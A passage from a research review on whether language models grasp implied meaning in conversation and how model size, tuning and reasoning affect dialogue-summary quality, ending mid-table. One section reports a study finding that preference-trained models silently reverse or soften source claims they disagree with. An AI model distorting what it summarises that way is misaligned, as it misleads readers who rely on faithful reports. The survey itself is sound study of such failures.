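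The models' ranking changed when they had to explain the implied meaning of 32 lines themselves. Linguistics students rated the reasonableness of GPT-4's explanations 4.24 on average, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 3.17 and CausalLM's 2.33. In one scene, a drunk man protests that a jar of wine is too big to finish. His sister asks whether he can't drink some twenty times that much in one go, mocking his boasting. One of the weaker models explained that she had come to accept his drinking. The prompt had identified her line as having an implied meaning, so the model failed to interpret the line rather than to notice it.

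*VakyArth* (2026), which covers Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, finds a persistent gap between models' scores on multiple-choice questions and on inference tasks about pragmatic meaning. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) finds that models, especially open and mid-sized ones, are often better at judging whether a sentence is pragmatically appropriate than at producing an appropriate one.

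### The effect of tuning and size

The best-known early test, from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), measures whether models can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no. It uses 600 exchanges. For example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and Juan replies, "I have to work". The researchers added "which means no" to one copy of each exchange and "which means yes" to another, then checked which copy most models gave a higher probability. They couldn't see the probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they asked those models for the answer directly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

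| Model | Training after general text | Correct, no examples in the prompt | Correct, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere (52B) | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot (2.7B) | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | Instructions, one for each dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command (52B) | Instructions, a new one for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
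| ChatGPT | Instructions, a new one for each example | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | Instructions, a new one for each example | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| People (average) | | 86.2% | |

The two Cohere models give the cleanest comparison, because one is an instruction-tuned version of the other. With five examples in the prompt, tuning added about 10 points. Training on conversations didn't help BlenderBot, although it is also by far the smallest model in the table. Ruis and colleagues conclude that varied instructions matter, but acknowledge they can't be certain because the companies didn't publish how they trained their models.

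In one series of tuned models from OpenAI, accuracy also rose with size, from 56.5% for the smallest model to 72.3% for the largest, without examples in the prompt. No other group of models improved significantly with size unless the prompt contained examples.

Some of these differences reflect the test's format more than the models' comprehension. Cohere-command improved by 15 points when it saw five examples. Ruis and colleagues repeated this experiment with random answers attached to the examples, and performance didn't fall. The examples apparently showed the model what kind of answer to give, rather than how to interpret an indirect reply.

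The researchers also sorted some of the items by how much context they need. If someone asks "You know all these people?" and the reply is "Some", it means "not all" in almost any setting. If someone offers a nightcap and the reply is "I've gotta get up early", it means "no" only because people who get up early avoid late drinks. GPT-4's advantage over Cohere-command came mostly from items like the first, and the two models were about equally accurate on items like the second. Ben's remark about the flight is like the second, so GPT-4's higher overall score may matter less for summaries than it seems.

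Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *PUB*, covered a wider range with 14 tasks and about 28,000 questions. They compared three sizes of Llama 2, each with and without further training for chat. These are the scores on a task in which the model picks the meaning of an indirect reply from four options:

| Size of Llama 2 | Base model, no examples | Chat model, no examples | Base model, three examples | Chat model, three examples |
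|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37.1% | 45.6% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| 13B | 46.9% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 63.9% |
| 70B | 66.9% | 67.2% | 75.9% | 71.5% |

Model size mattered more than chat training here. With no examples, chat training added 9 to 12 points for the two smaller models but almost nothing for the largest. With three examples, the largest base model did better than its chat version. Sravanthi and colleagues find the same general pattern across the benchmark.

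Results on individual tasks can be very different. When the models sorted indirect answers into five categories, such as "yes" and "yes, subject to some conditions", chat training raised the 7B model's score from 10.9% to 62.7% but lowered the 13B model's from 50.6% to 27.9%. The 7B base model scored well below the 20% expected from guessing, so it probably had trouble with the answer format.

The highest scores in *PUB* also need careful interpretation, because its charts show each model's best result across several ways of asking. In a task where models judge whether an assumption behind a conversation is valid, the correct answer is "valid" about 84% of the time. With one of these methods, all six Llama models scored 84.12%, presumably by answering "valid" every time. With a different method, the 70B chat model scored 21.5%.

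Flan-T5 scored highest on the five-category task, at 85.3%, but its training data had included the dataset used for the task. Its score fell to 71.6% when the prompt also stated the implied meaning, which should have made the task easier. The model had probably learned that particular task rather than how to interpret indirect answers in general.

### From written stories to sitcom dialogue

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested newer models on 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. The items cover eight phenomena: coherence, deceit, humour, indirect speech, irony, broken maxims, metaphor and yes/no implicature. Each language has three sets:

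- 165 short stories written for testing. In one, a man asks his date where she lives, and she says that she lives on the moon.
- 60 longer items built on sitcom dialogue, from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. The researchers replaced the characters' names to make the source harder to recognise.
- 718 short yes/no exchanges from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used.

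In one test item from a sitcom, Mark tells Tom he is ready to go home. Tom says he has only just arrived, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing." Mark means that Tom can drive him home straight away. In the literal answer option, Mark is pleased about the coincidence, and a summary that reported this would leave out his request.

Cao and colleagues ran eight models with their built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so the scores don't show what these models can do when they reason first. In English, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97.5% on the written stories and 86.4% on the dialogue tasks. Llama-3.3-70B's average fell much further, from 78.3% to 46.6%.

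These averages mix tasks with different numbers of options. Guessing gives 50% on a yes/no item, 25% with four options and 20% with five. A simple correction puts them on one scale:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance), with all scores in per cent.

Correcting scores for chance sets guessing at 0% and a perfect performance at 100%. For example, Llama-3.3-70B scored 64.9% on the yes/no exchanges and 46.7% on the sitcom items about broken maxims, which have four options. After correction, these scores become 30% and 29%, so the model did about equally well on both.

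The next table gives corrected scores for English. The first two columns both average scores for humour, irony and broken maxims, and differ only in where the items came from.

| Who answered | Written stories | Sitcom dialogue | Yes/no exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98% | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 62% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 35% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58% | 23% | 30% |
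| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 21% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 23% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30% | 13% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27% | 15% | 39% |
| Native speakers | not tested | 70% | not tested |

Every model did worse on the sitcom dialogue than on the written stories, and increasing model size helped less there. Before correction, Qwen3-32B's average was about 16 points higher than Qwen3-4B's on written stories, but under 7 points higher on dialogue. The dialogue gain is smaller partly because that average includes the yes/no exchanges, on which the larger model did slightly worse. But the difference remains without them. The corrected score rose from 33% to 67% on the written stories and only from 23% to 35% on the sitcom items.

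The comparison is still rough. Each sitcom score is based on 20 items per phenomenon, so each item is worth 5 points on its task, and the 4B model is a later release than the other two Qwen models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did worse than Qwen3-4B on the yes/no exchanges, which is odd because it did so much better on the dialogues. How the question was asked may have caused this.

Gemini-3.5-Flash outscored the native speakers on all three types of English sitcom item: 78% to 66% on humour, 95% to 85% on irony and 87% to 79% on broken maxims. In Chinese it was ahead on humour and irony and one point behind on maxims. The researchers compared it with about ten students in each language, whom they had told to go with their first natural interpretation. The correct ending in the humour items is the original punchline, which a model might have memorised if the sitcom is famous, even with the names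 changed. Still, this result makes it hard to claim that current models can't understand implied meaning in short dialogues.

The other models' results depend partly on the language. Averaged over all the tasks, the four from American companies scored 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four from Chinese companies scored 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. Llama-3.3-70B got 10% of the Chinese sitcom jokes right, half the score expected from guessing. A model that handles English chats acceptably may therefore miss a lot in another language.

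### Too literal, or too imaginative

When the models in *PILAPS* were wrong, they mostly chose the literal reading. Literal readings made up 79% of their errors on the English stories and 66% on the Chinese ones. On the English sitcom items about irony, the eight models together chose the literal reading in about 25% of all their answers, compared with 6.5% for native speakers. Literal readings also made up a larger share of the models' errors than of the native speakers' in all three kinds of sitcom item and both languages. Some of the human figures are based on only about 20 errors.

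Cao and colleagues also tried two ways of prompting models to reason before answering. In chain-of-thought prompts, they told the model to think step by step. In theory-of-mind prompts, they asked it about the speaker's thoughts, feelings and intentions.

| Set and language | Literal share of errors: plain prompt | Chain of thought | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written stories, English | 78.9% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
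| Written stories, Chinese | 66.0% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Sitcom dialogue, English | 52.4% | 54.7% | 50.7% |
| Sitcom dialogue, Chinese | 47.0% | 50.9% | 46.2% |

Theory-of-mind and chain-of-thought prompts moved the share slightly in opposite directions. Theory-of-mind prompts also raised accuracy on the sitcom items, by 3.3 points in English and 5.9 in Chinese. Chain-of-thought prompts helped most with the yes/no exchanges, raising accuracy by 5.7 points in English and 3.4 in Chinese. Gemini-3.5-Flash did slightly worse with either prompt.

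The most successful theory-of-mind prompt asked what the speaker intends "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". This is useful when every test item has a hidden meaning, but in an ordinary meeting, where people mostly mean what they say, it might encourage a summariser to infer meanings that the speakers didn't intend.

*DRInQ*, by Arai and Ren (2026), mainly tests for that opposite mistake. The benchmark keeps the wording of a question fixed and changes the situation. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a game, he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers. The model chooses from five interpretations, and each wrong one would be right in some other situation, so a model can't succeed just by learning what a question usually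 means.

GPT-4o wrote the situations and interpretations, and people then chose the interpretation that fitted best. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five people agreed, and picked 400 difficult ones for their main comparison. OpenAI's o3 scored 67% on these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65%, and GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 62% each. GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model, scored 45%. The human average was 88%. (The paper's introduction instead names GPT-4o as the best model, with 76%, which doesn't match its table of results.)

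The gap between models and people comes partly from how the researchers chose the items. They kept only questions on which four out of five people agreed, which almost guarantees a human score of at least 80%. They then selected the difficult items partly because models and people had disagreed about them. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82%.

Arai and Ren describe two typical errors. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the meaning "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In the other, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. The model took this as an apology for not considering the child's love of music, but the parent just wanted less noise.

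The models appear to interpret too literally in *PILAPS* and to read too much into questions in *DRInQ*. The answer options explain much of the difference. In a typical *PILAPS* item about irony, one of the three wrong options is literal and the other two are fairly implausible, so a model that answers wrongly is likely to choose the literal one. In *DRInQ*, only one of the five options is the question's default meaning, and the rest are different implied meanings. Neither benchmark can show which mistake a model would make more often in a summary, where it has no list of options to choose from.

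In *DRInQ*, the same words mean different things in different situations, which is close to the paired dialogues that a test of summaries would need. But a narrator describes each situation, often with a word such as "sternly", "panicked" or "sheepish". Chat logs and meeting transcripts have no narrator, so a summariser has to infer the mood from the conversation.

### "Some" and "all"

Other recent tests focus on scalar implicatures, such as inferring from "some athletes smoke" that not all do. People make this kind of inference less reliably with other pairs of words. For example, people who hear that the coffee is warm don't always conclude that it isn't hot.

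Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models on 60 such pairs. Larger Flan-T5 models generally did better when answering written questions, but Qwen2 showed no consistent improvement between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The question format had a clearer effect, as the models were much more likely to choose the implied reading when they saw both readings together than when they judged one at a time. However, the implied reading is always option 1 in the prompts Cho prints, so a bias towards the first option could explain some of the improvement.

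The scoring also counts the implied reading as correct for every pair, including "warm" and "hot", so a model could get a nearly perfect score by making the inference more often than people do.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines reasoning models, including some of the newest in any of these tests. Its main finding is that thinking makes these models read "some" and "or" more literally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 don't fit this pattern neatly. On yes/no questions, both drew the implied conclusion more often when they could think first. With three options, Sonnet drew it less often when it could think first, and Opus drew it about as often either way.

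Much of Sonnet's improvement on the yes/no questions came from a greater tendency to say yes. It also said yes more often when the sentence containing the implicature was missing, and it drew the implied conclusion less often when the question was reversed. Without these checks, Sonnet's results would have looked like evidence that reasoning improves pragmatic understanding. Opus shifted slightly towards the implied reading whether or not the question was reversed.

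The same paper quotes results for Qwen3-8B from another benchmark, ImplicatureX. Without thinking, this small model recognised every scalar implicature (such as "some" implying "not all"), and with a short thinking budget it recognised 80.4%. On implicatures from naturally occurring conversation, it scored only 42.0% without thinking and 38.0% with it. A perfect score on scalar implicatures is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles indirect remarks in real conversations.

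Scalar implicatures are also unusually easy to preserve in a summary. If Priya says that she has paid some of the invoices, a summariser can write "Priya has paid some of the invoices" without inferring anything, and readers will understand that others are still unpaid. Shortening this to "Priya has paid the invoices" would be a mistake. Copying the speaker's words doesn't work nearly as well for Ben's remark about the flight.

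## Model size, instruction tuning and reasoning in summary quality

Several studies have compared larger and smaller models, or models with and without reasoning, on conversation summaries rather than comprehension tests. None counts pragmatic errors separately. Most report completeness, faithfulness or overlap with a human summary, and a misread remark may not affect any of these scores. The two main studies also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

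### How OmniCSEval scores a summary

The largest comparison, by Zhou and colleagues, tests 28 models on a benchmark called OmniCSEval. It contains 1,800 English conversations from 13 existing datasets, with 300 in each of six settings: everyday chats, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, medical consultations and meetings. The conversations range from 128 to about 32,000 tokens. Each model received the instruction "Summarize the above conversation", with no examples or length limit, which produced 50,400 summaries.

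To measure completeness, Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts in each conversation and then reviewed its own list. Human experts checked only the facts it rejected, so nobody could add an implied meaning that it had missed. All the facts on a list count equally, so for one everyday chat, "Bart agrees to unlock the door for Pat" counts as much as "Pat is not a painter".

DeepSeek-V3.2, an LLM judge, scored the summaries for completeness, faithfulness and conciseness (the share of sentences that convey a key fact). To check its faithfulness verdicts, three students labelled 2,625 facts from 120 summaries. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported facts and on unsupported facts, was 0.871, the highest of seven candidates. The students could consult other language models on hard cases, which may have raised their agreement with the judge.

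In the full benchmark, the judge accepted about 95% of all facts, so it can't have rejected many supported ones. If the students' facts were typical, a balanced accuracy of 0.871 means it missed roughly a quarter of the unsupported facts. It probably missed the plausible ones most often, including circumstantial inferences.

### Turning reasoning on

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, covered 71.7% of the key facts, compared with 60.1% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying architecture but doesn't reason first. R1 was slightly less faithful, at 95.7% to 96.2%. (The main results table in the paper prints 95.3% for R1, but the text gives 95.7%, which is also the average of the six settings.)

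The two models also had different training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Three other models allow a cleaner comparison because users can turn their reasoning on or off.

| Model or pair | Same model with reasoning off and on | Completeness, without → with reasoning | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | No | 60.1% → 71.7% | 75.8% → 83.4% | 96.2% → 95.7% |
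| Qwen3-235B, Instruct → Thinking | No | 59.8% → 68.9% | 76.9% → 83.6% | 95.3% → 93.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 57.3% → 61.7% | 81.4% → 85.8% | 95.5% → 95.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 55.2% → 60.0% | 77.6% → 81.6% | 94.2% → 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 50.9% → 56.8% | 76.6% → 81.3% | 92.9% → 92.6% |

For these three models, reasoning added 4 to 6 points of completeness, about half as much as in the other two pairs. Faithfulness never improved, and it fell most for Qwen3-235B, where unsupported facts rose from 4.7% to 6.1% of the total. GPT-5 was about as faithful as the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first (96.4% and 96.3%), but it covered far more of the key facts (81.7% compared with 59.6%).

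Reasoning helped most with long conversations. On meetings, it raised completeness by 8 to 13 points for the three models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. On everyday chats, it raised the two Qwen models' scores by 3 or 4 points and lowered GLM-4.6's by nearly 5. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model find the important parts of a long transcript. If it also helped much with indirect remarks, the gain on chats might have been larger, although Gemini's lists may not include what those remarks implied.

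Models that reasoned longer did not reliably write better summaries either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.6 used many more reasoning tokens than GPT-5-mini but covered fewer key facts. GLM-4.6 even reasoned longer about simple conversations than about complicated ones.

### Why another study found the opposite

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Not?*, found that reasoning models wrote worse summaries. They compared three reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason first. The tests used SAMSum, DialogSum, a set of Chinese customer-service chats called CSDS, and QMSum, in which the summary of a long meeting has to answer a question. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for word overlap with human summaries, on a scale from 0 to 100:

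| Without reasoning / with reasoning | SAMSum | DialogSum | CSDS | QMSum, product meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 47.0 / 45.1 | 40.8 / 38.0 | 53.1 / 51.0 | 30.8 / 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 47.2 / 43.9 | 41.5 / 37.6 | 54.4 / 51.5 | 28.8 / 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 44.9 / 43.6 | 39.2 / 36.1 | 52.4 / 49.9 | 30.3 / 22.0 |

(The table uses product meetings because the paper's overall QMSum figures are identical to those for committee meetings, which looks like a copying error.)

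Both studies tested R1 and V3 on conversations from SAMSum and DialogSum, but Zhou and colleagues found that R1 did slightly better on these conversations, with completeness of 86.4% against V3's 82.1% and faithfulness of 93.8% against 93.5%. The studies may have used different versions of the models, but differences in scoring probably explain more of the disagreement.

In an example from Jin and colleagues, Oli writes that there has been a car accident on Circle Drive and that he tried to get to the Circle Mall. Pavel says it's on the news and nobody died, and Katie replies, "Thank god". The human summary mentions only an accident on Circle Drive, near the mall, with no fatalities. V3 wrote, "There was a car accident on Circle Drive, but thankfully there were no deaths." R1 wrote that Oli told Katie and Pavel about the accident near the mall, that Pavel confirmed it was on the news with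 no fatalities, and that Katie was relieved.

R1's summary contains 9 of the 15 words in the human summary and V3's contains 7. But R1 used 28 words and V3 only 14, so R1 has the lower F1 score, at 18/43 (0.42) compared with 14/29 (0.48) for V3. If the summaries were scored against a list of key facts instead, R1's extra details would not lower its score and might well raise it.

Jin and colleagues present this as a case of R1 being wordy and unfocused, which is fair if the reader only wants the news. However, R1 makes clear who said what, while V3 reports Pavel's statement as fact and uses "thankfully" as if the relief were the narrator's. Neither summary explains why Oli mentioned the mall, though he was probably saying that the accident had held him up. R1's reasoning includes the line that the trip "might explain why he's mentioning the accident", but it then treats the accident as the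 main focus, and the summary leaves the explanation out. So a summary may omit a possible implied meaning even when the model's reasoning picks it up.

The same difference in scoring affects the chats as a whole, because a model that is as brief as the human summarisers gains on overlap scores but loses on completeness scores. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, the human summaries average 36 tokens for SAMSum and 41 for DialogSum, while the key facts for an everyday chat add up to about 103 tokens. A summary that short can hardly cover them all, and the human summaries contain only 38.7% of the key facts.

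The examples in the prompts may have widened the gap. Jin and colleagues included 10 example summaries for SAMSum, 20 for DialogSum and 5 for CSDS so that the models could imitate the style of the human summaries. They chose these numbers by testing GPT-4o, which was also in the comparison. R1 used the examples, but they did not always help it. Its reasoning about the accident includes the remark that the example summaries "mention who is involved", which may be why its own summary names all three people.

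*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) provides some evidence for this effect. The study tested eight reasoning prompts with GPT-4.1 on eight datasets, of which only SAMSum contains conversations. Two of the reasoning prompts produced the highest overlap scores when no examples were given, but a plain request for a summary did best when the prompt included two examples.

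Yuan and Zhang also tested the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5, which scored lower than GPT-4.1 on overlap but higher on automatic checks of faithfulness. GPT-5 was also more faithful than GPT-4.1 in OmniCSEval, at 96.4% to 95.2%. But these are different models, so reasoning may not explain the difference, and the comparisons with reasoning turned on and off don't show the same benefit.

Jin and colleagues used no examples for QMSum, so examples can't explain the results on that dataset. Length explains part of them. The human summaries average 65 words, while QwQ-32B's average 312 and Qwen2.5-32B's average 176. A summary that contained every word of a 65-word reference would have an F1 score of at most 0.34 if it were 312 words long, and 0.54 if it were 176. But R1's meeting summaries were shorter than V3's and still scored lower, so some of the difference must come from content or wording.

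The researchers also had LLM judges rank the models' summaries of 100 SAMSum chats. The judges preferred V3 to R1 and Qwen2.5-32B to QwQ-32B, and ranked GPT-4o and o1 close together. But the researchers had told them to rank summaries by how well they matched the human one. The three judges, GPT-4o, V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, were also the non-reasoning models being tested, so each ranked its own summaries against the other models'. Zhou and colleagues avoided self-judging by keeping the judges separate from the models they tested.

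Reasoning models tended to include more of the important content in one study, while in the other their summaries were less similar to short human summaries. Neither result shows whether reasoning models understand indirect remarks better.

### Comparing sizes within a family

Models from different companies differ in training as well as size, so the table compares models within each family, from smallest to largest. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, but the names indicate the order.

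| Models | Completeness, all conversations | Completeness, everyday chats | Faithfulness, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without reasoning (8B, 14B, 235B) | 50.9%, 55.2%, 59.8% | 66.6%, 73.1%, 74.1% | 92.9%, 94.2%, 95.3% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning (8B, 14B, 235B) | 56.8%, 60.0%, 68.9% | 70.6%, 76.4%, 79.0% | 92.6%, 93.8%, 93.9% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, full) | 65.2%, 73.7%, 81.7% | 75.7%, 81.4%, 81.8% | 93.1%, 95.8%, 96.4% |
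| GPT-4.1 (nano, mini, full) | 42.6%, 60.2%, 60.1% | 56.9%, 73.5%, 71.5% | 93.4%, 95.5%, 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash Lite, Flash, Pro) | 57.1%, 58.7%, 70.4% | 66.2%, 67.0%, 75.6% | 95.6%, 95.1%, 96.0% |

The smallest model usually did worst, but beyond that, larger models were not always better. GPT-4.1 was no better than GPT-4.1-mini on either measure. The Qwen3 models improved with each increase in size, but the 235B versions came out three months after the smaller ones, so their gain may not come from size alone.

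Like reasoning, size often helped most with long conversations. GPT-5 covered 75.1% of the key facts in screenplays, compared with 51.8% for GPT-5-mini. In everyday chats, the two were less than half a percentage point apart. In *PILAPS*, larger models also gained less in comprehension on sitcom dialogue than on written stories.

Reasoning can also help a smaller model match a larger one in coverage of key facts, but not in faithfulness. Qwen3-14B with reasoning covered 60.0% of key facts and scored 93.8% for faithfulness, compared with 59.8% and 95.3% for the 235B model without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues recommend large models without reasoning when avoiding unsupported statements is the priority. That advice fits the Qwen3 results better than those for GPT-5, which had the highest overall faithfulness of all 28 models.

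### Short chats and missing background

Almost every model was least faithful on everyday chats, even though these are the shortest conversations in the benchmark. This may be because speakers leave some of their meaning unstated. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the chats being open-ended and informal, but they didn't test whether unsupported facts tended to occur where speakers had left something out.

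All 28 models summarised customer-service conversations more faithfully than chats, by about 3 points on average (94.8% to 91.8%). The comparison is rough, but both kinds of conversation usually have two speakers, and the customer-service ones are longer, averaging 266 tokens compared with 215. The low scores for chats therefore can't just be a result of their length. Customers and agents are usually strangers and have to spell out what they want, which fits the explanation about unstated meaning. But many of these conversations are also formulaic train and restaurant bookings, which are easy to report correctly for other reasons.

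The high scores for meetings may have more to do with the model's freedom to leave out unclear remarks. A 10,000-token meeting still contains plenty to report without them, but in a 200-token chat the unclear remark may be the main point. A better test would be to add the missing background to a chat, such as who Johnny's parents are, and see whether the number of unsupported facts falls.

*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether background material helps systems understand meetings, but didn't compare models by size or reasoning. It generated artificial meetings along with the emails, slides and voice samples of an imaginary organisation. A system that included GPT-5.5 named the right person for an action item 48.5% of the time with only the recording, and 69.0% with all the other material as well. For a system built on Gemini 3 models, the figure rose from 6.9% to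 63.0%. The voice samples probably account for much of this improvement, since a model can't work out a name by reasoning if nobody says it. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which makes meeting software.

### Base models and tuned models

OmniCSEval can't show what instruction tuning contributes, because it includes no base models. Comparing BART's errors with GPT-4's can't show this either, since the two models differ in size and many other ways. Isolating the effect requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

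The closest comparison for conversations, *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models* (Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues, 2023), is old. It compared three base models of about 7 billion parameters with tuned versions of each. The overlap scores are ROUGE-1, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Overlap, SAMSum | Overlap, DialogSum | Summary length as a share of the chat, SAMSum |
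|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.14 | 0.16 | 57% |
| Alpaca, a tuned Llama | 0.18 | 0.17 | 35% |
| Falcon, base | 0.14 | 0.16 | 59% |
| Falcon, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.22 | 34% |
| MPT, base | 0.14 | 0.16 | 58% |
| MPT, instruction-tuned | 0.15 | 0.16 | 61% |
| MPT, tuned for chat | 0.17 | 0.19 | 64% |

Falcon improved the most, and its summaries also became much shorter, closer in length to the human ones, which were about 18% as long as the chats. Human raters also scored tuned models higher than base models. A base model is built to continue text, so after a chat and the word "Summarize:" it may write more chat. Tuning teaches it that a summary should follow. This improves the output but doesn't show that the model understands the speakers better.

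These overlap scores are a particularly poor measure of how well a model understands a conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.14 on SAMSum, the same as the base models, because its summaries were on average almost twice as long as the chats. Manuvinakurike and colleagues asked people to check some of the summaries for invented content and wrong speakers, but they don't report those errors separately for base and tuned models. There seems to be no newer comparison of this kind on conversations, and none that covers implied meaning.

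### What later stages of training can change

Developers usually follow instruction tuning with further stages, such as preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness after each stage, though on written documents rather than conversations. They wrote pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim, which the model would agree with in one document and disagree with in the other. The measure is the difference in how often a model faithfully reports claims it agrees with and claims it disagrees with.

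For Tulu 3 70B, an open model, the gap was 4.2 points after instruction tuning and 31.2 after preference training. The kind of error also changed. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of summaries that silently reported the opposite of the source rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The gap also grew with model size, from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. When the prompt told the larger Llama model to reason first, the gap grew to 40.7 points.

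In a conversation, the equivalent would be a patient who tells a doctor that antibiotics cured her flu. The summary should report her claim, even though antibiotics don't work on flu. If the model corrected it, the summary would hide a misunderstanding that the next doctor needs to know about. This would be the reverse of viewpoint distortion, since the summary would replace the patient's claim with a correction from the model.

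Zahraei and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect carries over to dialogue. Their results for 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation give some reason to expect a milder version. Only two of the 4,592 responses from seven models silently reversed the claim. The models mostly softened it, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". The study counts such softening as unfaithful, so its scoring would need to change for conversations, where "the patient says" is the right wording.

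## Methods aimed at implied meaning

Larger models and better general training can improve summaries without specifically addressing implied meaning. Methods that target it directly are rarer. Kirstein and colleagues matched 97 techniques to their six groups of difficulties, but their overview lists only one paper under comprehension, the group that includes implied content. Other relevant techniques appear in different groups or were published later. They add information to the transcript, change how the system chooses a summary, or change the prompt or the model's training.

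### Labels, links and graphs

A dialogue act is a label for what a turn does, such as asking, suggesting or agreeing. In the exchange about folding chairs, these labels would mark Ana's first message as a request and Ben's last one as a promise. Goo and Chen built a summariser around dialogue acts in 2018. Chen and Yang (2021), in *Structure-Aware Abstractive Conversation Summarization via Discourse and Action Graphs*, gave BART more detailed information, in the form of two graphs for each SAMSum chat:

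- The discourse graph links related turns. A parser chooses from 16 types of link, such as "question-answer pair", "clarification question" and "correction".
- The action graph records who does what. Simple rules replace pronouns, so Amanda's message "I'll bring it to you tomorrow" becomes "Amanda'll bring cakes to Jerry tomorrow". Another program then extracts the person, the action and the object.

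BART processes the chat as usual but can also use both graphs as it generates each word of the summary. In Ana and Ben's exchange, the discourse graph could link Ben's reply to Ana's question, a link a summariser needs to infer that he means no. The action graph would record only that a flight lands at six.

The discourse graph raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 45.15 to 45.89. When Chen and Yang replaced it with random links, the score was 45.28, so most of the gain came from what the graph contained. The parser often made mistakes, with F1 scores of 0.775 for finding links and 0.557 for naming their type. BART scored poorly on 160 test chats with or without the graphs, and these chats had more links and actions than average.

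Coreference links connect words that refer to the same person or thing. *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization* (Liu, Shi and Chen, 2021) includes a chat in which Max asks Payton for good sites to buy clothes from, and Payton later mentions a love of reading. Plain BART's summary mixed up the speakers, describing Payton as looking for clothes and Max as liking books. A version with coreference links attributed both correctly, although the two summaries had similar ROUGE scores.

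The program that found the links was trained on ordinary documents and often missed the speaker's name at the start of a turn. Liu and colleagues corrected its output, which removed about 19% of the wrong links, and tried three ways of giving the links to BART. They report the best SAMSum scores at the time. The method helps with misattribution and with words like "them", but it only links things already in the transcript.

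### Adding inferences to the transcript

Kim, Joo and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap! Injecting Commonsense Knowledge for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, add guesses about what speakers leave unsaid. Their system, SICK, has three steps:

1. COMET, a model that makes everyday inferences, produces 25 suggestions for each message, such as what the speaker wants or what might prevent an event.
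2. Another program compares the suggestions with the message and keeps the one closest to it in meaning.
3. SICK inserts this suggestion after the message, and BART summarises the expanded transcript.

An extended version, SICK++, also trains BART to reproduce inferences that COMET draws from the human summary. This discourages BART from ignoring the added text.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the chat about Fergie's national anthem. In a later model's summary of that chat, Alyssa likes the performance. SICK adds the inference that the speaker wants "to make fun of someone", and in the human summary Derek and Alyssa make fun of the performance.

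Other suggestions are less helpful. When Charlie asks, "Do you really believe that dreams can mean something?", COMET suggests both that Charlie is a sceptic and that Charlie intends "to believe in something". Step 2 then favours the suggestion most similar to the message, which may not be the most likely one. This is a particular problem for indirect answers. "Ben wants to meet his sister" is probably more similar to Ben's remark about the flight than "Ben isn't coming", so SICK might discard the implicature.

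COMET also processes each message separately, so its inferences wouldn't take Ana's earlier question into account. Kim and colleagues tried a version that also uses earlier messages. It scored slightly higher on SAMSum and slightly lower on DialogSum.

The table compares the gains on SAMSum. In both studies, people rated factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Method | ROUGE-1, plain BART → with method | Accuracy rating, plain BART → with method | Accuracy rating of human summaries |
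|---|---|---|---|
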